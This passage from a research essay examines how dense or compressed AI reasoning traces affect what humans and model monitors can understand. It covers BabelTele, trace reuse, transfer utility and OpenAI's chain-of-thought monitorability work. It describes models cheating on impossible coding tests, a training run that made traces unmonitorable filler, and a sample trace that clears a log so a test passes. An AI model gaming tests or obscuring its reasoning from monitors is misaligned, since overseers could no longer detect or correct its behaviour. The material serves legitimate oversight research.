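Surviving patterns can also help show whether apparent nonsense is worth translating. Codebreakers calculate the chance that two letters picked at random from a text are the same. This chance is about 6.7% for English and 3.8% for random letters, and a substitution cipher leaves it unchanged. If it is close to 6.7% in a long unreadable text, the text may well be enciphered English. Similar counts of the words in a strange trace, rather than its letters, could suggest whether the words follow regular patterns,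 though a few lines are far too short for that. Regular patterns would not prove that the text means anything, because a model can produce nonsense that follows them too.

Shannon's calculation also assumes that the hidden message is in a language the codebreaker knows. A model might use a word for a distinction English has no word for, and then none of the 32,768 candidates would be right. The calculation further assumes that the key stays the same throughout the message. "Redwood" has a range of loosely related meanings, so evidence from one trace may not carry over to the next. The meaning of "watchers" shifted while o3 was in training, so a reader who had worked it out from an early checkpoint could have misread a later one.

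## Do readers understand dense reasoning text less well?

Weaker AI models benefit less from the tersest reasoning traces than stronger models do, and in one small test people understood an extremely dense text less well than the original. But the dense texts in these experiments also differ from the plain ones in length, vocabulary or the steps they include, so none of the experiments isolates the effect of density.

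### Text written only for models

In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite documents in as few tokens as possible for a language model to read. They prompted the models to pick the densest word from any human language, replace phrases with symbols or emoji, and keep every detail. They call the result BabelTele.

One example condenses a Chinese court judgment about the sale of a home. The fragment `π&Δ1 sign K` means that the buyer and the developer signed the contract. A list at the top of the text explains π and Δ1, but not K. American law students use π for plaintiff, Δ for defendant and K for contract in their notes, so a lawyer could follow this fragment more easily than most people. The same lawyer might not understand the text a few lines later, where it switches to Chinese legal terms.

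To compare human and model readers, the researchers took ten long passages from the reading-comprehension collection QuALITY, with three multiple-choice questions on each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a BabelTele version and an ordinary summary of each passage.

| Measure | Original | Summary | BabelTele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that a readability formula counts as difficult | 36% | 56% | 80% |
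| Perplexity under Llama-3-8B | 9.6 | 11.3 | 176.6 |
| The same in bits per token | 3.3 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

Under the eight models Zhu and colleagues tried, BabelTele's perplexity was 14 to 22 times that of the originals, or about 4 extra bits per token.

University students read either original passages or BabelTele versions. With BabelTele, they answered fewer questions correctly and rated the task as harder. Gemini's accuracy on the same questions stayed high, so a text can become much harder for people while a model still reads it well.

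This evidence is thin, though. It rests on 30 questions about 10 passages, and the paper does not report how many students took part. The students did not read the summaries, so it is unclear whether their loss came more from the strange notation or from the shortening. Gemini was also reading text it had written. The perplexity figures can't separate these causes either, because they reflect mismatch as well as density.

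The paper's abstract reports 99.5% "semantic fidelity" at 27.9% of the original length. Fidelity means a reader's accuracy on questions about the text, divided by its accuracy with the original. The 99.5% matches the best results of a larger experiment, in which six models each read text written by all six. Claude answered 203 of 214 questions correctly from the originals and 202 from GPT-5.4's versions. The table shows how much of its accuracy with the originals each reader kept, for four of the six writers.

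| Reader | Text by GPT-5.4 | Text by Claude | Text by Gemini | Text by Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 88.1% | 74.8% |
| Claude | 99.5% | 99.5% | 88.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemini | 96.2% | 95.7% | 90.9% | 79.3% |
| Kimi | 96.0% | 97.0% | 85.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen | 98.0% | 92.1% | 88.6% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek | 95.5% | 95.5% | 88.1% | 73.8% |

Which model wrote the text mattered more than which model read it. Four of the other five models did better with Kimi's text than Kimi did, which suggests that Kimi wasn't using a private code. It had more likely left out or garbled details needed to answer the questions. GPT-5.4's text may have been easy to use partly because it kept more. On another set of documents, GPT-5.4 removed about 75% of the text, Gemini more than 95%, and the other models between 80% and 90%.

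Accuracy also doesn't measure how much effort the reading took. DeepSeek wrote an average of 473 reasoning tokens per question with the original passages, 773 with GPT-5.4's versions, and 2,493 with Kimi's.

Giving up readability sometimes gained little. In a test of memory for long conversations, Gemini answered 64.8% of questions correctly from the full text, 62.5% from BabelTele, and 61.1% from ordinary summaries with almost as many tokens as BabelTele.

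### Reusing another model's trace

Models produce BabelTele on request by rewriting finished documents. Luo and colleagues tested how well models can use one another's reasoning. They took the traces that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had written for 80 competition mathematics problems, removed the final answers that followed the traces, and gave the traces to other models. Each reader had to answer without any reasoning of its own.

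Every reader could use the traces of Sol and Opus with little loss. Astra's traces had the highest compression ratios of the three. Strong readers came close to Astra's own accuracy when using them, but weaker readers fell short, most of all Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. The weaker readers still did much better with Astra's traces than without help.

Often these readers failed even though the trace contained the right answer. Astra's trace stated it explicitly for 73 of the 80 problems.

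| Reader of Astra's traces | Wrong answers out of 80 | Wrong although the trace stated the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 16 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15 | 11 |

In one of these problems, a test has four questions, each equally likely to be on algebra, combinatorics, geometry or number theory. The task is to find the probability that number theory appears, given that the other three topics all do. Astra's trace counts 24 arrangements with number theory and 36 without it, then ends with "conditional24/60= 2/5. Provide concise." Haiku answered 2/5, Nano answered 2/3, which is 24 divided by 36, and DeepSeek answered 4/7.

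Another problem has two cases, which contribute 512 and 511 paths for each of 20 starting points. Astra adds the two cases and gets 20,460, then writes "But same column endpoints neglected!" before working out that the neglected paths do not exist. Nano answers 20 × 511 and DeepSeek answers 20 × 512, so each kept only one case.

Luo and colleagues suggest that heavy shortening can make a trace too hard to understand for readers below a certain level of ability. Their experiment fits that idea but, as they acknowledge, does not establish it, because the three writers' traces also differ in correctness, content and style. The amount readers recovered also did not consistently match their ability. The researchers report that Nano and DeepSeek recovered different amounts from Astra's traces despite similar ability, though their error counts differ by only one problem.

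The strong readers may also have succeeded without understanding the traces. Opus solved 72.5% of these problems without writing any reasoning, so a strong model may barely need the trace. And when a trace states the answer, a reader can copy it without following the argument. Asking readers to find a faulty step would be a better test of understanding.

The researchers predict that if someone expanded Astra's traces by writing out the missing steps, weak readers would recover most of what they lost, while strong readers would do about as well as before. They have not tested this. A test would help separate the effect of missing steps from the effects of other differences between the writers. Since Astra's traces are shorter mostly because they leave out steps, restoring articles and verbs alone might not help much.

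### Transfer utility

Roytburg and colleagues avoid part of the copying problem by cutting traces off partway. They gave a small model the beginning of a trace and let it finish the problem, then repeated this, adding three sentences each time until the trace ended. The readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. They scored only traces that had led to a correct answer.

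Suppose that μ(x) is the readers' average accuracy after they have seen x% of a model's traces. The model's transfer utility is the average of μ over the whole trace, measured in steps of 2%:

transfer utility = (1/50) · Σ μ(x), for x = 2%, 4%, ..., 100%

A high score means that a weak reader can take over early in the trace. A trace scores 0.60 if the reader gets the answer right at every point after the first 40%, and 0.02 if the reader needs the whole trace.

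A second measure shows how evenly the help is spread. The researchers record the point at which a reader first answers correctly, then calculate the entropy of those points across all the traces. The entropy is low if most first correct answers come at the same point, as when a model tends to state the answer in its first sentence. Unlike the earlier measures, this one describes the readers' progress rather than the text.

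The table ranks six of the study's twelve models. Redundancy here means repeated meaning, not repeated wording, so a file compressor might rank the models differently.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for short traces | Rank for low redundancy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 3 |
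| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 7 |

GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi almost swap ranks between the last two columns, though other models fit the pattern less well. Gemma wrote the shortest traces but ranked seventh for usefulness.

Length could explain much of this. Transfer utility had a correlation of 0.68 with trace length. A correlation is to be expected because the first tenth of a long trace contains more text than the first tenth of a short one, and because a model that finds the answer early and then checks it at length leaves the answer in most of the fragments that readers see.

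Because an answer that appears early in the text can be copied, Roytburg and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the fragments that end before the right answer first appears. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original ones, so copying does not explain most of the differences.

Their control for length is less convincing. They subtracted the part of each score that length could predict and ranked the models by the remainder. This ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the original, which they take as evidence that the scores reflect content. But the remainder always has a correlation of √(1 − r²) with the original score, where r is the score's correlation with length. This formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rankings. Here r is 0.68, which gives 0.73. The result therefore shows only that length accounts for a little under half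 of the variation in scores, and the rest could be content or noise.

A separate monitoring test provides better evidence. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro insert an error into correct traces and asked small models whether each trace's reasoning was sound. On mathematics problems, Phi-3-Mini detected errors better in traces from models with higher transfer utility, with a rank correlation of 0.85, or 0.75 after correcting for length.

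Phi caught 81% of the DeepSeek-R1 mathematics traces that contained the model's own errors, 73% of Kimi's and 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The models did not all fail on the same problems, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

The relationship was weaker for logic questions from law school admission tests, and it disappeared for graduate-level science questions after the correction for length. The small models judged science traces only slightly better than chance, probably because they lacked the necessary facts. A reader can see from a trace how each step follows from the last, but the trace may not help them judge whether a claim about chemistry is true.

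### Are longer traces easier to monitor?

Researchers at OpenAI found that they usually are. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested whether one model could tell from another's trace what that model was doing. In some of their tests, for instance, a programming task is impossible, so a model whose code passes the checks must have cheated. They score the monitor with

score = share of real cases it detects × share of other cases it correctly clears

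A monitor that detects 90% of real cases and clears 95% of the rest scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, while random guessing scores 0.25. The monitor was usually GPT-5 Thinking, which generated long reasoning before each verdict.

In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitorability scores tended to rise when models reasoned for longer. The paper concludes that a developer can run a smaller model with more reasoning instead of a large model with little. The smaller model performs almost as well and is easier to monitor, but needs more computation. Asking the model follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also helped, especially when the monitor could read the new reasoning as well as the new answer.

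This finding is about the length of a model's reasoning. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to mention what it is doing, even if every sentence is as dense as before. But a model can also become harder to monitor without any change in length. In one of the training runs, Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for writing traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Most of the fall in its score came from much shorter traces. Partway through training, however, the length levelled off while the score kept falling, and the traces became filler words such as "Weasel".

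Scores also followed trace length during the ordinary reinforcement learning of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They rose early and then mostly held steady, apart from a dip for Codex Max. The result for o3 is surprising, because the meanings of words such as "watchers" were shifting during its training. Guan and colleagues note that odd language should lower the score if it hides something the monitor needs, so the monitor could apparently interpret o3's vocabulary well enough on most of the tests. But all the monitors were OpenAI models, and the researchers acknowledge that these may share language habits with the models whose traces they read. If so, they may understand wording that other readers would not.

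Later results are more mixed. On mathematics, the small monitors in Roytburg and colleagues' study also tended to do better with the models that wrote longer traces. On the science questions, one of these monitors, OLMo-3-7B, caught 41% of the inserted errors in Gemma-3-27B's short traces but only 14% in DeepSeek-R1's long ones and 9% in Kimi's. Roytburg and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Arike and colleagues in which wordy traces made weak monitors less effective. Weak monitors may miss the few lines that matter in a long trace, which strong monitors can probably find.

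### From model readers to people

These experiments mostly use models as readers because models are cheap and can read thousands of traces. The choice of reader matters because, in an example from Guan and colleagues, a model may reason honestly in French, but a monitor that can't read French can't use that reasoning. People and models also differ in what they can read. BabelTele's mixture of Chinese, English and emoji is much harder for most people to read than for a model trained on text in many languages. But someone who remembers school probability could easily read the answer off Astra's "24/60= 2/5", which two models failed to do.

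Missing steps are the problem most likely to affect both people and small models. A trace that leaves out a division doesn't help a reader who can't do it unaided. Results about vocabulary are less likely to carry over from models to people. Models learn from much of the same text, and sometimes from one another's output, so wording could confuse people well before it confuses any model.

Density may also help people in some cases. Roytburg and colleagues cite studies in which wordy or redundant material took more mental effort to read, and few people could stay alert through a trace of 28,000 tokens. They did not test human readers, and they recommend that future work compare transfer utility with people's experience. It is not yet known whether Kimi's traces, which came first for small models, are also the easiest for people to read.

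### An experiment with human readers

A direct test would give people several versions of the same trace, each changing only one thing. The example below uses the earlier line about a programming task. The ratios are for DEFLATE without a wrapper.

| Version | Text | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | `The test checks the log. If the log is empty, the test passes, so clear the log.` | 0.76 |
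| Terse | `Test checks log. Empty log passes, so clear log.` | 0.92 |
| Renamed | `The test checks the cup. If the cup is empty, the test passes, so clear the cup.` | 0.76 |

The terse version keeps every step and every term, so it differs from the plain one in density. The renamed version keeps the grammar, the steps and the length, and its compression ratio stays the same, as it does with any consistent renaming. In a real experiment, the traces would be several pages long, and the researchers would measure density on windows of equal size.

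The study could use about 60 real traces from open models, half of which contain a mistake or a plan to cheat. Editors would prepare the terse and renamed versions, and a second person would check that nothing else had changed. Each participant would read only one randomly chosen version of any given trace. Participants should know the subject well enough to follow the plain version. Another group would answer the questions without a trace, to show how often people guess correctly.

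The researchers need to ask two kinds of question. "Does the conclusion follow?" tests whether readers can follow the logic, and a reader of the renamed version might answer it perfectly. "What is the model about to erase?" tests whether they know what the words refer to. The researchers should also record reading time, because the terse version is still harder to read if people get the same score but take twice as long. They should record confidence because readers who confidently believe that the model is about to empty a cup are worse off than readers who know they are confused. A fourth version with an invented word such as "fep" would show whether an obviously strange term at least makes people suspicious.

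The experiment would have to be much larger than Zhu and colleagues' questionnaire appears to have been. Suppose readers answer 80% of questions correctly with the plain version and 70% with another. The researchers would need about 290 independent answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. In practice they would need more, because answers from the same person or about the same trace are not independent.

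Participants could also read several traces in a row with the same renaming, which would show how quickly people work out a private vocabulary from context. If they learned it more slowly when the traces were also terse, that would support the idea that the dropped words help readers understand the remaining ones.

Missing steps need a separate comparison because leaving out a step changes a trace's content as well as its density. Editors could restore the missing steps in traces with gaps, like Astra's. Comparing the two versions would test Luo and colleagues' prediction on people as well as on models.

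Small and large models should read all the same versions as the human readers. If the versions that lower small models' scores also lower people's scores by a similar amount, developers could use small models in place of human readers. If renaming lowered people's scores far more than the models', a good score from a model monitor would be weak evidence that a person could follow the trace.
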